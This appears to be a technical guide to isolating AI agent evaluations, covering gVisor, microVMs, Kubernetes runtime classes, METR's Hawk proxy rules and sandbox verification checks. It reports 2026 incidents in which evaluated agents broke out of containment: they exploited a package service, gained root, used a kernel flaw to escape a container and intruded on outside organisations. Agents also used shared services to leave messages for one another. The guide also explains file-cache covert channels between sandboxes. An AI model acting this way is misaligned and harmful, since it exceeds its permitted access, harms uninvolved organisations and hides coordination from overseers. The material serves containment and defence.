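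Virtual machines are also vulnerable to processor side channels. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude these attacks from their comparison, but they cite one study that tested them against Firecracker and another that used processor frequency to identify activity under Docker, gVisor and Firecracker. For most evaluations the risk is small, because the samples contain few secrets. It is greater if the same machine holds model weights or credentials, which is a good reason to keep those on other hardware.

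### Leaks through shared files

In July 2026, *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* showed that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image can communicate through the host's file cache, as ordinary containers can. If one sandbox reads part of a shared file, another can then read that part faster.

The researchers used this to send messages. To send one bit, the first sandbox read one of two agreed parts of a file. The second sandbox then timed its own reads of both parts and took the faster one as the message. On a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor and a hard disk, they measured the following:

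| Runtime | Bits per second | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| runc | 478 | 0% |
| gVisor with KVM | 357 | 0.06% |
| gVisor with Systrap | 291 | 1.96% |

At the Systrap rate, a 1,000-character message would take about 28 seconds to send. Two samples that are supposed to work independently could exchange an answer in that time without a network connection, if both knew the method.

A second experiment tested whether one sandbox could observe another that wasn't cooperating. The victim was a WordPress website with a MySQL database, and the attacker tried to tell which of six actions, such as logging out or publishing a post, had just occurred. With Systrap, the attacker identified the action in 97.7% of trials. With KVM, accuracy averaged 49.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and ranged from 100% for logging out to 0% for creating a new user.

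The test setup made this easier than it would be in practice. In each trial the researchers stopped the website, cleared the cached file and restarted the site before the action. The container that cleared the cache ran under runc, even in the gVisor tests. An attacker confined to gVisor would have to clear the cache from inside the sandbox or wait for other activity to do it. The KVM result doesn't show that KVM is safer, since KVM carried messages more reliably than Systrap in the first experiment.

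Background activity made the signal easier to detect because it slowed reads from disk much more than reads from the cache.

A virtual machine doesn't necessarily prevent the leak, which depends on how the machine gets its files. With Cloud Hypervisor and virtual disks stored in ordinary host files, a read took an average of about 288,000 processor cycles normally and 102,000 after another machine had read the same data. This timing signal disappeared when the researchers made the host bypass its cache, with averages of 277,000 and 284,000 cycles, and when the virtual disks came from a dedicated physical drive.

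The study didn't test these storage settings with gVisor. Giving each sample its own copy of the image should remove the shared file the attack relies on, but it uses more disk space and memory. If independence between samples is essential, running them on separate machines is simpler.

### GPUs and the driver in the host's kernel

gVisor relays GPU commands to the NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel, and Google Cloud warns that it doesn't protect against every flaw in this driver. It still protects against flaws elsewhere in Linux, so it remains more restrictive than an ordinary container with the same GPU.

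On Google's service, gVisor also limits GPU use to programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs. It works with common data-centre GPUs such as the T4, L4, A100 and H100, but not with the older P100 and V100. It supports only the newest and the default driver versions, so a task that requires a different version may fail even on a supported GPU.

Google also advises against letting sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU isn't fully isolated between them. An evaluator should give each untrusted sample a whole GPU, which can be expensive. Google's microVMs don't support GPUs, so they aren't an alternative.

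### Whether a microVM is stronger

Google's Kubernetes documentation states that a microVM provides stronger isolation than gVisor because the code runs in a dedicated virtual machine. The introduction to security in gVisor's own documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but objects to their cost and to the idea that isolation requires them. Lewis and Pratt argue that hardware virtualization needs expensive machines to run safely and quickly, while gVisor can run almost anywhere that Linux runs.

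Both designs put two barriers between the agent and the host:

| | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the agent's calls | The Sentry, written in Go | A full Linux kernel, mostly in C |
| What an attacker faces after taking over that kernel | The host's Linux kernel, through a seccomp filter | The program that runs the microVM, and KVM in the host's kernel |

An agent in a microVM can probably take over its own kernel more easily than it could take over the Sentry. The guest runs Linux, a large body of code that received about 3,500 CVE numbers in the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. But taking over the guest kernel gives the agent control of only one virtual machine. The argument for microVMs is that the remaining interface to the host is small, because the processor leaves the virtual machine only for certain events, which software outside it then handles.

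That software also has flaws. In 2026, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each published their first flaws that could lead to an escape from a virtual machine, apart from one potential case in an old version of Firecracker. Google also uses Cloud Hypervisor for its microVMs. The flaw in Cloud Hypervisor was a memory error in the code for virtual disks, rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity. According to the security notice, an attacker could turn it into a full escape. The developers released a fix the day they announced the flaw. Flaws in the host's kernel, such as Januscape and PwnEscape, can also expose a microVM's host.

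gVisor had no published escape in the same two years, but the totals are too small to rank the designs. The amount of scrutiny also differs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing programme for Firecracker or libkrun, and Cloud Hypervisor's developers checked that their fuzzing tests compiled but didn't run them continuously. libkrun's record of zero flaws may mean only that few people have looked.

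Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. Programs could reach 5 of them under gVisor and between 7 and 12 in the microVM products. This comparison favours gVisor more than it should, because a feature reached in a microVM usually belongs to the guest's kernel, so an attack on it wouldn't by itself affect the host.

Keeping a sandbox up to date may matter more than which design it uses. Arrakis, a sandbox product based on Cloud Hypervisor, had stayed on the same Cloud Hypervisor version for 471 days, during which 12 newer releases came out. E2B had not changed the default Firecracker version for its self-hosted installations for 399 days, and that version still lacked the fix for a serious flaw 44 days after the fix was released. An up-to-date copy of gVisor could be safer than either, even if microVMs are stronger in principle.

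An evaluator can also run gVisor inside a virtual machine. But if several samples share that machine, only gVisor separates them from each other, so the most dangerous evaluations justify a separate virtual machine for each sample.

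## Network access and credentials, which these layers do not judge

gVisor and microVMs both make it harder for code to take over the host, but an agent with a network connection can do harm without taking over anything. A network namespace gives the sandbox its own network devices, and gVisor's network stack builds the packets that leave it. Neither determines whether the agent should be contacting the server at the other end, or whether the data in the packets should leave. gVisor's *Security Model* tells users to apply network rules at the container level. It warns that an attacker doesn't need extra privileges in a container if the host has a flawed service that the container can reach over the network. In its words, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

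gVisor does offer a place to attach such rules. In an experimental mode that gVisor's *Networking* describes, the Sentry hands its packets to a separate program on the host, which has to do the filtering. Only the sandbox's main network interface works this way, so traffic on any other interface bypasses the filter.

Suppose an evaluator lets an agent install software by connecting its sandbox to a mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from the public index, and blocks all other connections. The mirror has internet access, credentials and bugs of its own. If one of those bugs lets the agent control what the mirror fetches, the agent has internet access too. The host's kernel would not block this, because the sandbox sends only ordinary traffic to a permitted server.

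### Three incidents in 2026

OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations exploited a flaw in an internal package service to reach the internet, then broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration had left evaluations connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of an evaluation for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access.

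Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports a breach of a kernel or container boundary. Anthropic says its models used an open path and didn't deliberately try to escape. AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

OpenAI's agents did cross boundaries of this kind. On 9 July, two of them separately gained root access in the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. When the second tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls still blocked it, and it got out only through the package service. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and gain root on its host machine. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

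A stronger sandbox would therefore not have closed the route through the package service. But the network controls outside the sandbox still worked after an agent became root on the virtual machine, which is a good argument for keeping those controls independent of the sandbox. OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster.

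### Closed unless someone opens it

For example, a sandbox that METR's Hawk runs on Kubernetes can by default reach only the cluster's DNS server, which translates host names into addresses, and the other containers of its own sample. Uploading a copied file to an outside server therefore fails unless someone has allowed the connection. Hawk turns each task's settings into rules for Cilium, a program that controls network traffic in Kubernetes.

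At Hawk's standard level, a task's sandbox definition can grant internet access. At the strict level, only the configuration of the eval set, a group of tasks that Hawk runs together, can do so. If the eval set names no hosts, Hawk rejects any task that requests internet access. The strict level is useful for third-party benchmarks, because one line in a task's Compose file could otherwise put that task online without the evaluator noticing.

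Internet access in Hawk applies to a whole sandbox. If a sample contains an agent and a database, and the Compose file gives the database `network_mode: bridge`, the agent gets internet access too. Only `network_mode: none` keeps a container offline regardless of the others, and it also cuts the container off from them. Hawk rejects some Compose files that ask for a separation it can't enforce.

The harness can still send commands to the sandbox and read its files, normally through Kubernetes' control interface. Each command's output goes to the harness, its logs and usually the model's provider, so a password that an agent prints leaves the sandbox even if the sandbox has no network access.

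### Named hosts and a proxy

A task that installs Python packages needs access to two hosts:

```yaml
isolation:
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
```

This setting also selects the strict level. Hawk matches names exactly and refuses wildcards, so `example.com` doesn't include `api.example.com`. On deployments that offer gVisor or certain microVMs, the traffic normally goes through a proxy that Hawk runs for each sample, outside the sandbox. When the agent uses `pip` to download a package, the following happens:

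1. `pip` reads an environment variable that Hawk has set, `HTTPS_PROXY`, and contacts the proxy instead of the package index.
2. The proxy decrypts the request, which it can do because Hawk has configured programs in the container to trust the proxy's certificates.
3. The proxy compares the host, the path and the method, which is the type of request, with its rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy looks up the host's address. It refuses private and reserved addresses, so a permitted name can't lead into the evaluator's internal network.
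5. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the package index, checks the index's certificate and forwards the request.
6. The proxy logs the method, host, path and result, and which rule the request matched.

An agent can't avoid these checks by deleting the environment variable. A program that ignores the variable, such as `ssh`, can't reach any named host, because the sandbox has no direct route to one.

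For hosts in `allow_domains`, the proxy accepts only the methods `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, with at most one byte of content. These methods normally retrieve information, while `POST` and `PUT` send it, so the agent can download a package but can't publish one in the usual way. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket are partial exceptions because `git clone` also uses `POST`. For these hosts, the proxy allows the requests that cloning needs and refuses those that would upload changes.

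METR points out that this restricts a request's method but not the contents of its path, query or headers. An agent could still send a copied password to an allowed host by putting it in the URL of a `GET` request. A host may also change something in response to a `GET`, even though it shouldn't. An evaluator should therefore consider what each host lets a stranger do and who can read what is sent to it, as well as whether the host is reputable.

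The evaluator can write narrower rules under `allow_requests`, for example to allow only one organisation's repositories on GitHub. Two other settings remove protection:

- If the operator turns the proxy off, `allow_domains` permits every kind of request to the named hosts, including uploads.
- `allow_domains: ["*"]` opens the whole internet. Under gVisor it also removes the proxy, so the evaluator loses the method limits and the request log. Some microVM setups keep a proxy, but it records only each connection's host, port and size.

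The proxy can also break tasks. It doesn't support WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC, and a browser with its own list of trusted certificates can't open encrypted pages through it. As with gVisor's missing features, running the reference solution under the same rules will find many of these failures before they affect a model's score.

The log may lose records, but the proxy still enforces its rules. Logs and alerts also help only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. When AISI's monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on 28 July, AISI ended all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had been going on since 25 July, and the monitoring didn't catch it sooner because it covered AISI's systems in general and wasn't designed to watch an evaluation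 in progress.

### Cloud metadata and internal services

A cloud virtual machine can usually request information about itself from a fixed address, 169.254.169.254. On Amazon's cloud, which Hawk uses, the response can include temporary credentials for the evaluator's account. A container on the machine might be able to make the same request, so Hawk blocks that address and a similar one that issues credentials to Kubernetes pods. It also blocks the main internal network, where the evaluator's databases and management tools may be. On Kubernetes, these blocks apply whatever the task or eval set requests, but they don't apply when Hawk runs a sample through Docker on a single machine.

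Blocking an address leaves existing permissions in place. A cloud key left in a task's image would still work if the sandbox could reach the provider's public address. All outgoing traffic from a Hawk deployment shares one public address, so an outside service that accepts requests based on the evaluator's address would also accept the agent's requests.

### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

Hawk keeps the model API key out of the sandbox, and in METR's design the runner doesn't have the key either. The runner calls models through a gateway, using a short-lived token that belongs to the person who started the evaluation. Hawk also rejects any configuration that contains an `api_key`.

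This prevents an agent from copying a key and running models elsewhere at the evaluator's expense. The agent still influences the runner's calls through the output of its commands, and the runner has open internet access.

Some tasks need a credential, for example to download a private dataset. Hawk can store it with the runner's secrets and have the proxy add it to permitted requests:

```yaml
isolation:
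  allow_requests:
    - host: huggingface.co
      paths: ["/my-org/*"]
      credential: HF_TOKEN
runner:
  secrets:
    - name: HF_TOKEN
```

A program in the sandbox sends its request without the token. The proxy checks that the path is on the rule's list, adds the token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The agent can use the token for the listed paths but normally can't read it. But if one of those paths returns a copy of the request's headers, the agent will see the token, so the rule should list only the paths that the task needs.

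The agent can also do anything the token allows on those paths, so a token that can only read one repository is much safer than one for a whole account. METR notes that the rule restricts the paths but not the account. If the agent has found somebody else's key, it may be able to send that key to the same host in another part of the request. OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had exposed online, and keeping the evaluator's own keys out of the sandbox doesn't prevent that.

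### Messages between samples

Hawk's network rules let a container contact others in its own sample but not those in another sample. This stops an agent from connecting directly to an agent in another sample or attacking that sample's database. Hawk enforces these rules on the sender, so they don't protect a sample from other programs in the cluster whose traffic is unrestricted.

Agents can still communicate through any service that several of them can write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in separate runs used the shared package service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up work. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub for others attempting the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

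This affects evaluation scores as well as security. If one sample can use another's discoveries, the attempts aren't independent, and their success rate may be misleading. Hawk's method limits block the ordinary ways of writing to a named host, but not every way of leaving a trace on one. Giving each sample its own package mirror would remove that shared service, but it would take more storage and maintenance.

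### What a closed network can hide

A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and study a target's public information. If an evaluation prevents all of this, a model may fail a task it could complete outside the evaluation, and the evaluator may underestimate the danger. AISI enabled internet access for this reason, and so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

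A closed network can also make tasks impossible by accident. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a training task that depended on online files the agent couldn't reach, and the agent tried to get around the restriction through the package service. In the July evaluations, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also spend longer on difficult tasks, so this doesn't prove that impossible tasks cause agents to attack their surroundings. But an evaluator who closes the network should check that each task can still be solved without it.

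Open network access can inflate results. OpenAI's agents went online to look for solutions, and an agent that finds one there hasn't shown that it can do the task. The greater harm may be to people who never agreed to take part. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they initially treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented this. Evaluators should give the model accurate instructions, but AISI is right that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds.

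For many tasks, an evaluator can provide the necessary packages, documents and target systems inside a closed network. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests. Simulation can also reveal behaviour that would be dangerous on the real internet. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a test needs the live internet, the evaluator can limit the agent to a few named hosts whose owners have agreed, and have someone watch the traffic during the run.

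## How evaluation systems apply the layers and check that they are in force

Most evaluators choose a sandbox type in a framework such as Inspect rather than creating namespaces or writing seccomp filters themselves. A few lines of configuration then determine which layers apply to the agent's commands. Some layers are off by default, and a sample that runs without one usually produces a normal-looking score.

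### Inspect's sandbox options

Inspect includes the `local` and Docker options. Kubernetes and Proxmox come as separate packages. The first three differ in their use of the four mechanisms:

| Option | Namespaces | Cgroup limits | Seccomp filter | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `local` | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | No |
| Docker | Docker's usual set, with a user namespace only if the daemon adds one | Those in the Compose file | Docker's default | Only if the evaluator selects runsc |
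| Kubernetes | The runtime's usual set, with a user namespace only if the pod asks for one | Those in the task's settings | Depends on the pod and the machine | Only if the pod's runtime class selects it |

Proxmox runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so none of the four mechanisms is the main boundary between the agent and the host. A task can still use them inside its virtual machine, for example to run containers.

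With the Docker option, an evaluator can use gVisor by installing runsc on the host, registering it with Docker and adding `runtime: runsc` to the service in the Compose file.

If a task has no Compose file, Inspect generates one with `network_mode: none`. A task's own Compose file replaces the generated one completely, and Docker Compose provides a network with internet access by default. An evaluator who adds a file to raise the memory limit therefore also gives the sample internet access, unless the file repeats `network_mode: none`.

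Inspect checks that Docker is at least version 24.0.6, but AISI notes that this check is for features and doesn't cover security updates. That version dates from 2023, so a host can pass the check and still have the runc flaws disclosed in November 2025. Inspect's ban on writable host directories doesn't stop a Compose file from requesting a privileged container, a host device or the Docker socket.

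### How a Kubernetes pod selects gVisor

Kubernetes uses an object called a RuntimeClass to give a container runtime a name that pods can refer to. The following configuration defines one and starts a pod with it:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: sample-1
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  containers:
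    - name: default
      image: eval-task:1.0
```

Red Hat's *Chapter 5. RuntimeClass [node.k8s.io/v1]* explains that the kubelet, Kubernetes' program on each machine, looks up the class before the pod runs. The kubelet finds the handler `runsc` and passes that name to containerd. According to GoLinuxCloud's *Run Sandboxed Containers with RuntimeClass and gVisor*, the handler must match the name of a runtime in containerd's configuration, and creating a RuntimeClass doesn't install anything on the machine.

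The class name does not determine which runtime is used. An administrator could create a class called `gvisor` whose handler is `runc`, and its pods would run in ordinary containers.

A pod won't start if its `runtimeClassName` refers to a class that doesn't exist, for example because the name is misspelt. Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes* shows the resulting error, `runtimeclasses.node.k8s.io "gvisor" not found`. But if the pod has no `runtimeClassName` at all, containerd uses its default handler, which is normally runc, and the pod runs with weaker isolation.

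### Hawk's two isolation levels

METR's Hawk runs Inspect samples on Kubernetes at one of two levels, standard or strict:

| Control | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the agent's calls | Usually the host's | gVisor's or a microVM's |
| User | Root | Root, unless the evaluator sets `non_root` |
| Capabilities | The container defaults, without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Six for root, and none for other users |
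| Gaining privileges through programs such as `sudo` | Allowed | Blocked |
| Seccomp filter | The runtime's default | The runtime's default |
| Root file system | Writable | Writable, unless the evaluator sets `read_only_root` |
| Who decides on internet access | The task | The eval set |

The six capabilities let root switch users and groups, change file owners, override file permissions, act as the owner of any file and signal other users' processes. On one kind of microVM, Hawk normally adds a seventh, which lets root use network ports below 1024.

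METR recommends the strict level for every evaluation that can run under it, but the default is standard unless the operator of the Hawk installation has changed it. An evaluator selects strict with one line, `isolation: strict`.

If Hawk can't apply one of `strict`'s controls, it won't run the eval set, and it normally stops before any sample starts. For example, it rejects tasks that add new samples during the run. It also rejects samples without a sandbox if the evaluator set `strict` explicitly. If `strict` is the installation's default, those samples still run, because they have no sandbox to restrict.

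Hawk rejects Inspect's `local` option at both levels and disables it inside the runner, so a task can't switch to it later. However, the task's own Python code still runs in the runner, and Hawk doesn't stop it from starting programs there.

### Why a task can end up in an ordinary container

Several settings can name a runtime for a Hawk sandbox. Hawk uses the first of these that applies, according to METR:

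1. the `runtime_class` in the eval set's `isolation` settings
2. `kata-lockdown`, a Kata microVM with restricted networking, if the task asks for it
3. the runtime that the strict level chooses
4. any other runtime class that the task names
5. the operator's default for the installation
6. the machine's default, normally runc

Suppose an evaluator runs a task at the standard level, and its sandbox settings contain only this:

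```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: my-task-image
```

Hawk creates sandboxes from a chart, a package of Kubernetes templates. The chart's built-in `default` service uses gVisor, so an evaluator who reads the chart might expect this task to use gVisor too.

But the task defines its own `default` service without specifying a runtime. Hawk gives such a service the value `CLUSTER_DEFAULT`, for which the chart creates a pod with no `runtimeClassName`. Neither the eval set nor the standard level sets a runtime. Unless the operator has set a default runtime, the pod runs under runc, and its system calls go to the host's kernel.

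A task gets the chart's gVisor default only if it leaves the service undefined. A task that needs its own image has to define the service, so it doesn't get the default, which is easy to miss. The METR task bridge, a package that runs METR's tasks in Inspect, also writes `CLUSTER_DEFAULT` for every sandbox without a GPU.

The evaluator can fix this by choosing strict, or by keeping the standard level and adding only the second kernel:

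```yaml
isolation:
  level: standard
  runtime_class: gvisor
```

An operator can instead make gVisor the default for all sandboxes that don't specify a runtime or are marked `CLUSTER_DEFAULT`. METR suggests this for clusters dedicated to cybersecurity or other untrusted evaluations. GPU services are exempt from this default.

Defaults may also change when another organisation adopts a tool. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* explains that AISI designed its Kubernetes plugin for its own infrastructure and that it may need to be adapted for other clusters.

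### When Hawk uses Nitro, gVisor or Kata

| Runtime | When Hawk uses it | What a task may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Sandbox, a Firecracker microVM on Amazon's cloud | At strict, where the operator has chosen it, or on request | User namespaces, 32-bit programs, io_uring and short bursts above its processor and memory limits |
| gVisor | At strict in other installations, for some sandboxes that Nitro can't run, or on request | Linux features that the Sentry lacks |
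| Kata, in a hardened version called glovebox | Only if the eval set or the task names it | 32-bit programs, GPUs, ARM machines and, with restricted networking, fast program starts |

Hawk runs some sandboxes on gVisor even where strict normally means Nitro. According to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, these include any sandbox with a storage volume, or with a service that needs more than 30 processors, 200 GiB of memory or 1,300 GiB of disk. METR also advises using gVisor for tasks that run bubblewrap or the Chromium browser's own sandbox, because both need user namespaces, which gVisor supports but the Nitro microVM's kernel doesn't.

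The other layers are still useful inside a microVM. Hawk applies a seccomp profile inside its Nitro microVMs. METR acknowledges that in the version that runs 32-bit programs, those programs can open an `AF_VSOCK` socket, which the profile otherwise blocks. METR doesn't explain why, but `socketcall` left a similar gap in Docker's profile.

Cgroups still matter with Kata. Each microVM runs in its pod's memory cgroup on the host, and the limit has to cover both the microVM's memory and the disk data that the host caches for it. A program that writes a lot to disk can therefore push the pod over its limit without using much memory itself. The host's OOM killer then kills the whole microVM, so the sample fails and the agent can't respond to the error.

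With restricted networking, Kata also records every program start, and each program waits until its record is complete. In METR's test on half a processor, a loop started about 35 programs per second, compared with about 410 without the wait. The difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once. A build that runs many small programs one after another could still miss its deadline, so an evaluator should time the reference solution under Kata before setting the deadline.

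### Rules that reject a weak sandbox

Kubernetes can check an object's configuration before accepting it, a step called admission. An admission rule protects against mistakes better than a default does, because it rejects a configuration that lacks the required setting.

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents and untrusted code in disposable environments. It publishes an admission rule, described in Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, that rejects any sandbox without `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. The rule also:

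- forbids privileged containers, host directories and the host's network, PID and IPC namespaces
- requires processor and memory limits for every container
- requires a non-root user with no capabilities
- blocks the credentials that Kubernetes can give a pod for its own control interface

The rule checks setup containers as well as the main one, because a privileged setup container could undo the protection before the agent's container started. The project's automated test submits one valid sandbox and 17 faulty ones, and passes only if Kubernetes accepts the valid one and rejects the rest.

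Google also enforces the gVisor requirement for Agent Sandbox on its own Kubernetes service, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* mentions Kata as an alternative, but a team using Kata would have to change the project's published rule.

The rule applies to Agent Sandbox's own objects, so a cluster where users can also create ordinary pods needs another rule for those. Hawk checks every pod after other programs in the cluster have finished modifying it. METR assumes that hostile task code may bypass the runner and send pods directly to Kubernetes. Hawk's rule therefore rejects privileged containers, host mounts and any setting that METR hasn't reviewed, whoever submits the pod. But it doesn't require gVisor or a microVM, because the standard level allows ordinary containers.

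METR doesn't require a non-root user in `strict` because most tasks aren't built to run as one, and a container whose image runs as root wouldn't start with that requirement.

### Matching the runtime to the risk

AISI presents Docker as an easy way to start, Kubernetes as suitable for more complex environments, and Proxmox as the choice for high-risk evaluations. It expects senior staff and technical leads to decide which protections each evaluation needs. METR instead recommends the strict level for everything except tasks that can't run under it.

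METR's approach seems safer for large collections of tasks, because nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. Risk assessments also become outdated as models improve, as AISI found with its decision to allow internet access. However, METR's approach requires more work on compatibility. For a few well-understood tasks, AISI's approach can avoid much of that work.

Other projects now start with a stronger boundary than an ordinary container. Ray, a system for distributed computing, has an experimental library that runs model-generated code under gVisor, partly for reinforcement learning. Docker lets a coding agent become root inside its microVM and relies on the virtual machine, rather than the user accounts inside it, to protect the host. Each microVM also has its own Docker daemon, so the agent can build and run containers without using the host's Docker socket.

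What the user shares with the sandbox can still put the host at risk. Docker's `sbx run` command gives the agent write access to the current directory by default. The agent could change a Git hook there (a script that Git runs automatically), and the user's next commit would run it on the host. Docker also warns that local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, run on the host outside the microVM. An evaluation is safer without a shared directory or local MCP servers.

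A hardened container on a disposable virtual machine is reasonable for routine coding tasks from a known source. Tasks from strangers and most cybersecurity tests justify gVisor or a microVM. If the task asks the agent to escape, each sample's sandbox should run inside its own virtual machine, since the evaluator has to plan for the agent to succeed.

### Silent fallback

Silent fallback occurs when a system responds to a failed sandbox by continuing with weaker isolation or none. For example, a harness might start each command in bubblewrap but run it directly if bubblewrap fails, so that the evaluation can continue. On an Ubuntu machine whose AppArmor settings block bubblewrap, every command would then run without a sandbox, yet the agent would still solve tasks and the scores would look normal.

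The program should stop rather than continue unconfined. Losing some computing time to a failed overnight evaluation is better than possibly exposing the host's files and credentials to hundreds of samples.

*Install the sandbox runtime*, part of Sema4.ai's documentation for its agent platform, warns that Kata can install successfully on a machine that lacks the virtualization support it needs. The problem then appears only when sandbox runs fail, which is inconvenient but safe.

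Hawk's switch from Nitro to gVisor is a safer kind of fallback. It happens only if strict chose Nitro automatically, not if the evaluator named Nitro explicitly. Like Nitro, gVisor keeps the agent's system calls away from the host's kernel, and the runner logs the reason for the switch. If the installation doesn't offer gVisor, Hawk refuses the run. Samples from the same eval set may still run at different speeds or have different Linux features, so the evaluator should record which runtime each sample used alongside its result.

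The best way to find a silent fallback is to break the sandbox on purpose. An evaluator can name a runtime class that doesn't exist, or put `runtime: no-such-runtime` in a Compose file, and then start one harmless sample. If the sample runs, something in the system ignores the failure.

### Checking a running sandbox

METR says Hawk doesn't yet test for sandbox escapes or automatically validate the network configuration before a cybersecurity evaluation. METR advises evaluators to inspect the final settings before a sensitive run. Evaluators can also test directly whether those settings took effect.

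The following commands run inside the sandbox. They should go through the same interface as the agent's commands, because a process started another way may have different restrictions.

```
grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp' /proc/self/status
cat /proc/self/uid_map
cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max /sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max
uname -r
dmesg | head
curl --max-time 5 https://example.com
```

The evaluator should run these checks before the agent starts, because an agent with root in the container could replace `dmesg` or `curl` with a program that prints the expected answer.

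From outside, the next two commands list each pod's runtime class and the handler behind each class. The first is adapted from a Kubernetes command for Agent Sandbox. The last command shows which runtime Docker used for a container.

```
kubectl get pods -o jsonpath='{range .items[*]}{.metadata.name}: {.spec.runtimeClassName}{"\n"}{end}'
kubectl get runtimeclass
docker inspect --format '{{.HostConfig.Runtime}}' <container>
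```

The hardened Docker container described earlier, with the user mapping that starts at 100000, would produce the results below. The gVisor and pod checks apply only to sandboxes that use gVisor or pods.

| Check | Expected result | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp status | `Seccomp: 2` | The process has a filter | Which calls the filter refuses |
| Capabilities | `CapEff` contains only zeros | The process has no capabilities now | That it can't gain any later, unless `NoNewPrivs` is 1 |
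| User ID map | `0 100000 65536` | Root inside is an ordinary user in the parent namespace | That the user can't read a shared file open to everyone |
| Memory limit | `4294967296`, which is 4 GiB | The kernel has the intended limit | That swap is off, or that the machine has 4 GiB free |
| Process limit | `512` | A fork bomb will reach a limit | That the task needs fewer than 512 processes and threads |
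| Kernel messages | gVisor's startup messages | gVisor answers the program's calls | That the Sentry's own restrictions are in place |
| Runtime in the pod | `gvisor`, with the handler `runsc` | The pod requested gVisor | That containerd's `runsc` entry really starts gVisor |
| Outside connection | The request fails | This request couldn't get through | That every other address and protocol is closed |

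A pod with a blank runtime class uses the machine's default runtime. A user map of `0 0 4294967295` means the container has no user namespace of its own, and `max` in a cgroup file means no limit.

#### Reading the results under gVisor

Some checks make gVisor look less secure than an ordinary container. METR reports that under gVisor `Seccomp` reads 0, a program can create a user namespace, and `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, a file that can restart a Linux machine, appears writable. These are the Sentry's own versions of the interfaces, and writing to that file doesn't affect the host. A script written for runc might therefore rate gVisor as the weaker sandbox, even though it is stronger. METR recommends judging an escape test by whether the agent reached the host, not by whether a dangerous-looking interface was visible.

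To check the outer layer, an evaluator has to find the Sentry's process on the host, usually named `runsc-sandbox`, and read its entries in the host's `/proc`. The `Seccomp` value should be 2. The user map is also worth reading because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry ran as the host's root user by default.

Catalyst Cloud's *Security* recommends running `dmesg` to confirm that gVisor is in use. `uname -r` is a quick second check, because the version it prints under gVisor normally contains `gvisor`. In a microVM, `uname -r` prints the guest kernel's version, which may happen to match the host's.

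For root at Hawk's strict level, `CapEff` should end in `eb` under gVisor. Linux numbers capabilities from 0 and represents each as one bit. Root's six are numbers 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose bit values add up to 1 + 2 + 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 235, or `eb` in hexadecimal. On Nitro, `CapEff` normally ends in `4eb` because of the seventh capability.

#### Testing limits and connections

A limit in a file is weaker evidence than a limit that works. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* asks for both the effective limits and tests that try to exhaust them. With a 4 GiB limit, this command should fail:

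```
python3 -c "x = bytearray(5 * 1024**3)"
```

When a test program tries to use more memory than the cgroup allows, the `oom_kill` count in the cgroup's `memory.events` file should increase. A Python `MemoryError` doesn't test the cgroup, because the request failed before the program used the memory. The evaluator should run this test on a machine with no other samples, in case the limit doesn't work. The test is particularly useful under gVisor, since actual memory use in AOS-Bench sometimes exceeded the limit shown inside its containers.

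A failed request can also be misleading, because `curl` may be missing or name lookup may be broken while a direct connection to an IP address would succeed. The evaluator should therefore try to connect to a hostname, an IP address and the cloud metadata address. If the task permits certain hosts, the evaluator should also check that a request to one of them succeeds.

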